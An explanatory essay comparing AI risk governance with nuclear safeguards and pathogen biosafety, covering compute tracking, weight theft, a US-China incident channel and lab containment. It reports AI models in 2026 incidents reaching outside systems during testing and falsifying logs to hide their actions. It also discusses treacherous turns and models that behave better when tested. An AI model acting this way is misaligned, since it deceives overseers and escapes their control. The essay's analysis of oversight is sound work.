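Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes nuclear war, engineered pathogens and self-replicating nanotechnology alongside badly programmed superintelligence. He excludes reactors, which he says have no chance of destroying the planet. Reactor safety can therefore rely on trial and error, while preventing nuclear war cannot. *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* similarly includes biotechnology and climate change among the areas where failing to act in advance could be fatal.

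Before the first atomic explosion, in 1945, some scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. That failure would have allowed no second try, so they relied on calculation. Bostrom notes that such an outcome is now known to be physically impossible. AI developers have no comparable theory from which to calculate what a superintelligence would do.

Some deadly threats allow more than one attempt. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposes calling a try critical if making it is likely to prevent further tries. Launching a superintelligence would qualify. An approaching asteroid sets a deadline, but if it is far enough away, people could send a second mission if the first failed. Releasing mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, might qualify if nobody could remove them from the environment afterwards.

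Some people might survive even a terrible failure and be able to learn from it. According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone.

AI shares the lack of a second try with nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so this alone does not make it different in kind. Governments already guard against disasters they cannot let happen even once, by running exercises, studying near misses and learning from smaller outbreaks. A small outbreak is informative because a virus does not behave well in order to cause a larger one later, whereas a misaligned AI might, according to the argument about treacherous turns. Small AI failures could then mislead the people studying them, making them a poor substitute for trial and error, but that depends on whether AI systems will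 really conceal their goals.

### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size doesn't depend in any simple way on how long the transition takes. For example, he points out that crossing a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

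Suppose that large nuclear arsenals create a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Over a century, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 4.9 per cent over fifty years. By contrast, if moving to superintelligence carries a 5 per cent risk, that risk is the same whether the move takes one year or thirty, unless people use the time to make the move safer.

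Reducing a state risk means lowering the yearly chance of disaster or leaving the dangerous condition sooner, for example through disarmament. Reducing a step risk means preparing before taking the step, and waiting if that allows better preparation.

Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. Suppose superintelligence, once safely built, would end the yearly 0.1 per cent risk. Delaying it by ten years would then add just under one percentage point of risk. The delay would be worthwhile only if ten years of safety work cut the step risk from 5 per cent to less than about 4 per cent. If superintelligence would not end the yearly risk, delay would not add to it.

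AI risk may not be clearly either recurring or one-time. If dozens of organisations hold dangerous models for decades, each year brings a new chance of failure, as with nuclear arsenals, and permanent inspection makes sense. If the danger lies mostly in one transition, most of the work has to be done beforehand, because inspections afterwards would be too late.

### The case for ordinary engineering

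Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that any such sudden transition will happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from the spread of those products through society, which they expect to take decades. They cite electricity as a precedent, because factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned their factories and working practices around electric power. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in hospitals, caution slows adoption further. On this view, failures will occur in limited settings, and people will have time to correct them.

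They therefore favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when harm occurs, over restricting who may have powerful AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a user who plans to advertise shoes from one who plans to steal passwords, so other safeguards, such as email filters, have to provide much of the defence. Restrictions would also concentrate AI in a few companies, and if the restrictions failed, society would have had less practice at defending itself.

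Some people who take existential risk from AI seriously also value resilience and extra time. The essay *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that resilience might be more tractable than alignment, because the odds that AI would win a conflict with humanity are not fixed. One commenter on *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that three years of work on near-human AI before clear superintelligence would make a takeover about three times less likely.

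But slow diffusion protects people only from systems that have to spread before they can do harm. A hospital's caution in adopting AI does not protect it from a model in the developer's own data centre, and some of the models in the 2026 incidents reached outside systems during testing. This objection applies less to resilience, since a well-defended computer network is harder to break into whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system.

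The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that AI is like other technologies, which engineers develop in increments, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. He also rejects the idea of general intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Set Sail For Fail?*, he defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and so expects "just better and better gadgets". *Set Sail For Fail?* replies that the danger is coherent even under his definition, because a system could outperform people at a wide range of goals in one environment, the Earth in this century, without being able to solve every possible problem.

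Yann LeCun compared AI with aircraft in a post in May 2024. He wrote that nobody in 1925 could have made long-haul jets safe because the turbojet had not been invented, and that safety later came from decades of careful refinement. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that those decades included many fatal crashes, all of which the aircraft industry survived. LeCun's comparison also assumes decades of work on something close to the final design. *How hard a problem is alignment* measures difficulty in person-years of effort and puts AI safety above steam engines but probably below the Apollo programme. It also guesses that the work is only 10 to 20 per cent done and not on course to finish in time.

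### Whether danger deters the makers

Companies also have selfish reasons to make products safe. If flying were too dangerous to be worth it, passengers would stay at home and airlines would go bankrupt. An unsafe technology can make the world much worse only if enough of the harm falls on people who don't use it, while its users still gain enough to keep using it. Even then, its makers usually have some reason to fix the problem.

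States have accepted such risks for military advantage. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In 1968 one crashed in Greenland. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory but could not offer the Americans a safer bomber. After the crash, the United States ended the airborne patrols and came to rely on missiles and submarines. The incentive to improve safety did eventually work, but only after accidents that people survived.

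An AI developer that fears its rivals has a similar reason to accept risk, and outsiders bore some of the harm in the 2026 incidents. The prospect of extinction gives developers less incentive to be careful than it seems to, because their leaders' own lives are a tiny fraction of what they would be risking. Those leaders would die along with everyone else, but they might still accept a small chance of that for a large profit, or because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise build the same technology first.

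### Whether safety measures could worsen the failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", argue that safety work itself may be dangerous. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so it would make her fall worse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

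1. A safety failure will occur. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide AI safety measures. The authors present this as a puzzle in which anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which premise is false.

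The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose that damage grows with the square of an AI system's power. Without safety measures, the system fails at power 5 and does 25 units of damage. With them, it fails at power 10 and does 100, so the measures seem harmful. But if they give the system a chance of never failing, the expected damage is 100 times the remaining chance of failure, and the measures are worthwhile once that chance drops below 25 per cent.

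Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough for this. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage needs no precision. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that arbitrarily powerful AI would need arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms.

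Another reply is to reduce the harm a failure does. Cappelen and colleagues answer that widespread damage is usually harder to undo than to prevent, but they concede that some measures do both, just as handles on a rock face help a climber avoid falling and give her something to grab if she does fall.

It may also be a mistake to judge an action by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is then hit first, but it still saves 2,000 people. Cappelen and colleagues accept this objection where the later disasters are certain, but reply that nobody can be certain of an AI catastrophe.

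The comparison with climbing is also weak because a climber who falls starts again from the ground, while AI developers keep their methods and computers after an accident. Withholding safety measures would therefore produce an earlier failure without necessarily making the next system less powerful. It would help only if the accident persuaded people to stop, and *AI Survival Stories* does suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban. But deliberately leaving systems unsafe in the hope that an accident leads to a ban would be reckless.

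Some evidence supports the third premise, such as Nielsen's example of ChatGPT. *What just happened?* also claims that the concept of alignment research was twisted towards increasing AI's capabilities.

Cappelen and colleagues exempt aircraft maintenance checklists and sterile surgical instruments, because those don't obviously make the technology more dangerous over time. They leave open whether reactors are exempt, because one nuclear accident might trigger others. An ordinary reactor seems exempt too, since back-up cooling doesn't make it grow more powerful.

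Dams are a harder case. A spillway, which releases flood water safely, can make engineers willing to build a higher dam, and a higher dam releases more water if it breaks. The second and third premises can therefore hold, but the first need not, because engineers can lower the reservoir or retire the dam before it fails. They can also set its height in advance, so that a better spillway makes the dam safer without leading to a taller one. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on capability that developers could not raise just because their safety measures had improved.

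## Comparison with nuclear weapons and fissile material

A limit on AI capability would work only if outsiders could check that developers were keeping to it. With nuclear weapons, inspectors can weigh the scarce plutonium or uranium that every bomb needs. Under many proposals for overseeing AI, inspectors would similarly measure a key ingredient, usually the computing power that developers use to train their models.

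### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, audits nuclear material roughly as an accountant audits a shop's stock. A state tells the agency how each facility is laid out and reports what material enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors measure the stock and compare it with the books. They call the gap "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

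Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300, ships 250 and has 547 left. It should have 550, so 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, but they may also be stuck to the inside of pipes, or the measurements may be slightly off. Measurement error is a bigger problem at large plants. A plant that processes 800 kilograms a year and can measure them only to within 1 per cent could be off by 8 kilograms, which could be enough for a bomb.

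Inspectors therefore check more than the accounts. They close containers with seals that show if anyone has opened them, and they install cameras to monitor storage areas between visits. They travel to uranium mines, enrichment plants, power stations and waste sites, sometimes at very short notice, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2022).

They also plan for cheating. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* lists ways a state might hide a diversion, such as falsifying records, replacing fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another site until the inspectors have left. Random checks help detect dummies. If a state has replaced 4 out of 100 fuel assemblies and an inspector tests 20 at random, the chance of testing at least one dummy is about 60 per cent. Unlike a dummy, an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test.

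The agency also has to decide how large a loss matters. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, compared with about 0.7 per cent for natural uranium.

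The faster a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, the sooner inspectors need to notice a loss. The agency estimates the conversion times as follows.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds of either | The same | 1–3 weeks |
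| Either material in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that the state already has the necessary factories and has built and tested the bomb's other parts. A yearly inspection might be enough for low-enriched uranium, but it would come far too late for plutonium metal.

Physics makes a threshold possible, though people still have to choose the number. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* presents the argument of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the agency's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower, which would make the plutonium figure 1 kilogram. A skilled bomb designer needs less material than a beginner, so what counts as "significant" depends partly on how skilled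 a designer the agency has in mind. But even the best designer needs some minimum amount of plutonium, and that minimum doesn't shrink every year.

### What researchers have borrowed for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is a systematic review of 43 English-language works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly draw on the nuclear case. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web, then followed up the references in the works she found. She excluded works that made no recommendations, barely engaged with nuclear history or theory, or only proposed extending existing law to AI weapons. These criteria favour researchers who find the comparison useful, so the review can't show how many reject it.

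She sorted the works into four problem areas. The first is the early history of a powerful technology. Ord (2022), for example, looked at how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. He concluded that a leading AI developer couldn't count on a long head start for safety work, because rivals would learn its key ideas even if its security were as tight as at Los Alamos.

The second area is rivalry between states. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which states would deter one another from seizing a lead in superintelligence by being able to attack the infrastructure needed to build it. The third area is international institutions and agreements, which includes most of the debate about whether AI needs its own IAEA. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where researchers are fairly optimistic that governments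 can adapt existing rules for reactors and other dangerous industries.

Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Researchers can borrow vocabulary for describing competition between states, learn which policies failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily because governments once took similar ones seriously. She points out that it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

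That is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but a comparison can be useful to researchers even if every nuclear safeguard would fail when applied to AI. Whether any would work depends on the details, and the most detailed proposal is to track computing power.

### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used the same number. An inspector could estimate the size of a training run from the hardware:

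operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds.

In training, a chip such as Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days.

Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, think chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects and only a few companies supply the most advanced ones. Governments could keep a register of chips and send inspectors to check that each one was where its owner claimed. But chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones would be harder to find than hidden plutonium. Baker (2023) is more hopeful, arguing that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification has been, provided governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods and institutions in advance.

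Inspectors would also need to know who was using the chips. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department added restrictions on access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, because Chinese organisations could rent computing capacity there without buying the restricted chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes the new rules. Nuclear inspectors never needed a rule like this because nobody can use plutonium remotely. Still, a data centre can keep records of its customers, and a government can demand to see them.

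The larger difficulty is that the threshold moves. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

after three years. For plutonium, the equivalent would be a significant quantity that fell from 8 kilograms to about 300 grams in the same time.

Nobody knows precisely how fast the computation needed for a given performance is falling. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated from language models from 2012 to 2023 that it halved about every eight months, a fall of about 2.8-fold a year. Their 95 per cent interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. The table shows how much the difference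 matters for a 100-day training run on the same chips.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 4-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 450 |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10²³ | 200 |

At first this is a difference in degree, because a regulator can lower the threshold every year and inspect more sites. But after six years of threefold improvement, the same model would need only about 40 chips, and the regulator would have to watch an enormous number of ordinary companies and universities, most of them doing nothing dangerous. More inspectors wouldn't solve that, so tracking chips would eventually stop working for a model of fixed capability.

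How soon that would happen is unclear. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the measured progress came from methods that help most at large scale, so efficiency may have improved more slowly for the small training runs that are easiest to hide. A given capability may also require a minimum amount of computation, although nobody has established one. Tracking chips could still give governments time to prepare. The developers with the most chips will probably reach a dangerous capability first, and if governments can see that happening, they may have several years before small groups can do the same.

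### Copies, companies and ordinary uses

Nuclear material accounting relies on the fact that material can't be in two places at once. If a thief takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, the plant has 8 kilograms less. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft.

Stolen model weights would also be much closer to a finished weapon than stolen plutonium is. The expensive computation is already done, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. There would be no 7 to 10 days of conversion in which to catch the thief, and recovering the stolen copy wouldn't prove that no others existed. Sastry and colleagues consider the release of model weights a risk that has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

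Stealing model weights differs in kind from stealing fissile material, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. No amount of effort would make material accounting detect that, so developers need another practice, such as controlling what data leaves their facilities. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them over a connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying them would take about 93 days, which would give guards time to notice. A limit that tight would also restrict how many customers the model could serve.

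Critics of the nuclear comparison often point out that private companies lead AI development, while governments built the first bombs. Hatz lists *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) among these critiques. Private ownership alone seems to be only a difference in degree. Private companies run many nuclear power stations, and IAEA inspectors enter them under agreements with governments. A government could also require an AI company to admit inspectors, though it would have to act faster and deal with more commercial secrets.

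The range of ordinary uses for AI chips is harder to deal with. Most nuclear power stations use uranium with about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, below the 20 per cent threshold at which the IAEA treats uranium as directly usable in a bomb. Inspectors can measure whether a sample exceeds that threshold. No similar threshold separates ordinary from dangerous uses of a data centre, because the same chips can forecast the weather, answer customers' questions or train a dangerous model.

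Hickey (2024), which Hatz also reviews, draws on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, to argue that governments should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart so that inspectors could one day verify an agreement. If engineers managed this, for instance with chips that kept a trustworthy record of their workload, AI would meet a condition for verification that it currently lacks.

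### From the Baruch Plan to an IAEA for AI

The first plan for controlling nuclear weapons went further than inspection. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan at the United Nations, under which an international body would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed as the Cold War set in. According to Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect AI agreements that lock in one country's lead to seem equally unfair to its rivals.

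Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They see no comparable understanding about AI yet.

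Several heads of AI companies would like an agency modelled on the IAEA. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) note that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as an example, but they argue that treating AI as a nuclear problem creates unrealistic expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Many researchers in Hatz's review also doubt that anyone could copy the agency directly, because it has had trouble enforcing its own rules and because software changes faster than institutions do.

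An exact copy of the IAEA system would also inspect AI thoroughly in most countries but not in those most likely to build a dangerous system. The five recognised nuclear powers accept IAEA safeguards only through voluntary offers, and *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the agency drew conclusions about "selected facilities" in those countries in 2024. Two of the five, the United States and China, are also the leading AI powers. Treaties between the nuclear powers themselves, such as the 1987 missile treaty, are a better precedent for inspections in these two countries.

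In autumn 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published an essay against using the atomic bomb as a model for governing AI. According to Digi24's Romanian summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, the essay makes several of the objections already described, including that people can copy and adapt AI models. It adds that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political will. The 2026 incidents were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage, so they are unlikely to sustain public pressure for oversight.

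The essay also disputes how well non-proliferation worked. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy thought 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Today nine do, but inspections are only part of the reason. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes, Israel bombed Iraq's and Syria's, and Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

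This is a fair correction, and it points to a weakness in plans for AI inspection that better measurement wouldn't fix. Inspectors can only raise an alarm, and someone then has to make the state stop. High costs helped persuade Sweden and Switzerland to abandon nuclear weapons, which had no civilian market, but for a state with a successful AI industry, stopping would cost more than continuing.

### How much of the record was luck

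Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there have been several close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships that were trying to force him to the surface. By most accounts another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. In November 1979, computers at the US air defence command showed a large Soviet attack that was actually data from a training exercise. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated the warning as a false alarm.

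The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence that the system for preventing it works well. If nuclear war had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year it would be 92 per cent, and at 3 per cent a year about 8 per cent. The record is therefore some evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it can't show whether the arrangements were good or people were moderately lucky. Copying those arrangements for AI would probably carry some of the same risk.

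Nuclear arms control arrangements have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China are all trying to upgrade their arsenals, including with tactical weapons that they consider "more usable", and warns of a more dangerous era without new restraints. AI governance based on these arrangements would therefore draw on a system that its founders no longer maintain well.

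Borrowing nuclear ideas could even do harm. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford University's CISAC, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race.

### The hotline and the AI incident channel

Messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct teleprinter link. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. He told the Soviet leadership that American aircraft in the Mediterranean were flying to a damaged American ship, so that nobody would think they were joining the war.

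In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a similar channel for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' versions, which describe a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

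The channel could let one government explain a cyberattack to the other, as the hotline let Johnson explain the movements of US aircraft. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. He writes that it is currently unclear how the other government would show that it had not ordered an attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to alert the other swiftly to a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

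A hotline works best when each government knows what its own side is doing. Johnson knew where the aircraft were going because his own navy had sent them. A government might not know that a company's AI agents had broken into a foreign network, or might find out days later. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Setting up these rules is ordinary administrative work, so governments' lack of knowledge is a difference in degree between AI and nuclear weapons.

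Making the message believable would be harder, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack would also claim that its AI had escaped. The other side would want evidence, probably the AI system's activity logs. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that AI agents in a 2026 incident tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, so governments would need records that the agents couldn't alter.

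Loss of control over an AI system would also limit what a government could promise when calling a rival. Cold War leaders could offer to turn their own ships and aircraft around. If a developer can't stop its AI system, its government can offer a warning and technical help, which may be very valuable, but it can't promise that the system's attack will end.

The Chinese and US governments have kept talking. Their militaries held a fourth round of crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the AI dialogue. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

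Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower pledge to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons in human hands.

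Neither government has explained how anyone would check that the other was keeping to the new understanding. Inspectors can count missiles, but a foreign observer who saw one launched couldn't tell whether a person or a program had made the decision.

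## Comparison with pandemics and engineered pathogens

Inspectors have even less to count in biology than with missiles. A laboratory that grows anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded that the bacteria came from a US Army laboratory. An inventory would probably not have revealed the loss, because a thief needs to take only a few cells and can grow the rest.

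Material accounting fails for microbes for much the same reason it fails for model weights. Governments have spent decades guarding against pathogens without it, by containing dangerous samples, reviewing risky experiments, screening DNA orders, watching for outbreaks and vaccinating people. Each of these practices depends on a different assumption.

### Containing something that doesn't look for a way out

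Microbiologists sort laboratory work into four biosafety levels, which match the precautions to the danger of the organism.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing; ordinary benches |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Gloves; restricted access; cabinets for work that could create a spray |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Air that flows into the room, not out of it; ventilated cabinets for all open work |
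| 4 | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets; filtered exhaust; decontamination on leaving |

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, also uses biosafety levels to decide what laboratories must report. Under the current rules, level 2 laboratories must immediately report overt exposures, while level 3 and 4 laboratories must also report potential ones (NIH, 2026). AI developers could report near misses on the same basis, such as a model in a closed test trying to reach an outside network.

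Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, on laboratory biosafety levels. One difficulty is that microbiologists usually know which organism they are handling before work starts, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training. Developers could address this by treating every new model as highly dangerous until tests showed otherwise, as laboratories do with some unidentified samples.

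Pathogens still escape containment. In 1978 smallpox killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing escape infected nine people. The US Defense Department shipped live anthrax to other laboratories for years, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports. The same outlet's *Our Picks* lists a November 2026 *BMJ* article that describes laboratory leaks as "not uncommon".

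All these pathogens escaped through human error, not through any effort of their own. Laboratory staff can therefore prevent most escapes by sealing most of the possible leaks. This works much less well against an opponent that searches for the remaining gaps, such as a hacker or some of the AI models in the 2026 incidents.

Developers can restore containment by physically disconnecting a model from every outside network. But while virologists can study Ebola without ever letting it out, an AI company earns its money by connecting a model to its customers. Developers can realistically quarantine a model during testing, which is roughly what the 400 scientists who called for an international AI body wanted, but not once it is on sale.

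### Reviewing dangerous experiments in advance

Some biologists make pathogens more dangerous to learn how they might evolve. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka announced that they had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Critics call this "gain-of-function" research and argue that an escape could start the pandemic the research is supposed to help prevent.

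The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, adopted in July 2026, bars federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, which include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity and reviving an extinct one. An independent panel must review any experiment that might produce such an outcome before an agency can fund it. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work raises no such concern.

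The policy isn't fully in force. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline either passed on 17 November 2026 or falls on 16 January 2027. Research that the government suspended in 2025 stays suspended until the guidance and the review system exist. Science & Technology Review, a Chinese magazine, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Private research without federal funding is largely outside the policy, and stopping it would take a new law.

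Scientists disagree about the new US policy on gain-of-function research. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes case-by-case review because no list could cover everything biologists might try. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. Other experts, quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), fear that it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. AI safety researchers face a similar trade-off when they train a model to deceive people in order to test ways of detecting deception.

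Advance review works if experts can tell from a proposal roughly what the experiment might produce. The US policy sets the threshold at a "non-trivial likelihood" of a dangerous outcome, as judged by relevant experts. AI developers can often predict how much a larger model will improve on average, but they are much worse at predicting which particular abilities it will gain. A training plan therefore gives reviewers little basis for judging whether the model will be dangerous.

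Under the same policy, a scientist whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. AI developers could adopt a similar rule by testing models at intervals during training and stopping if a test reveals dangerous abilities. Reviewers would also have fewer projects to follow than in pathogen research, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. The difference in the vigilance required is therefore one of degree, as long as the tests detect those abilities.

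### Screening orders for DNA

In 2002 researchers made poliovirus chemically, which showed that some viruses can be made without a sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American system for screening nucleic acids as a progression of reactive steps since then. Leading DNA manufacturers agreed on a common screening protocol in 2009, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Their consortium covered about 80 per cent of the market, according to an older estimate in Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*.

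A supplier compares each order with known dangerous genetic sequences and checks that the customer is legitimate. According to a Rutgers University summary, the 2024 US framework also requires suppliers to report suspicious orders and keep records for three years. The framework first covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and set a lower minimum of 50 from October 2026.

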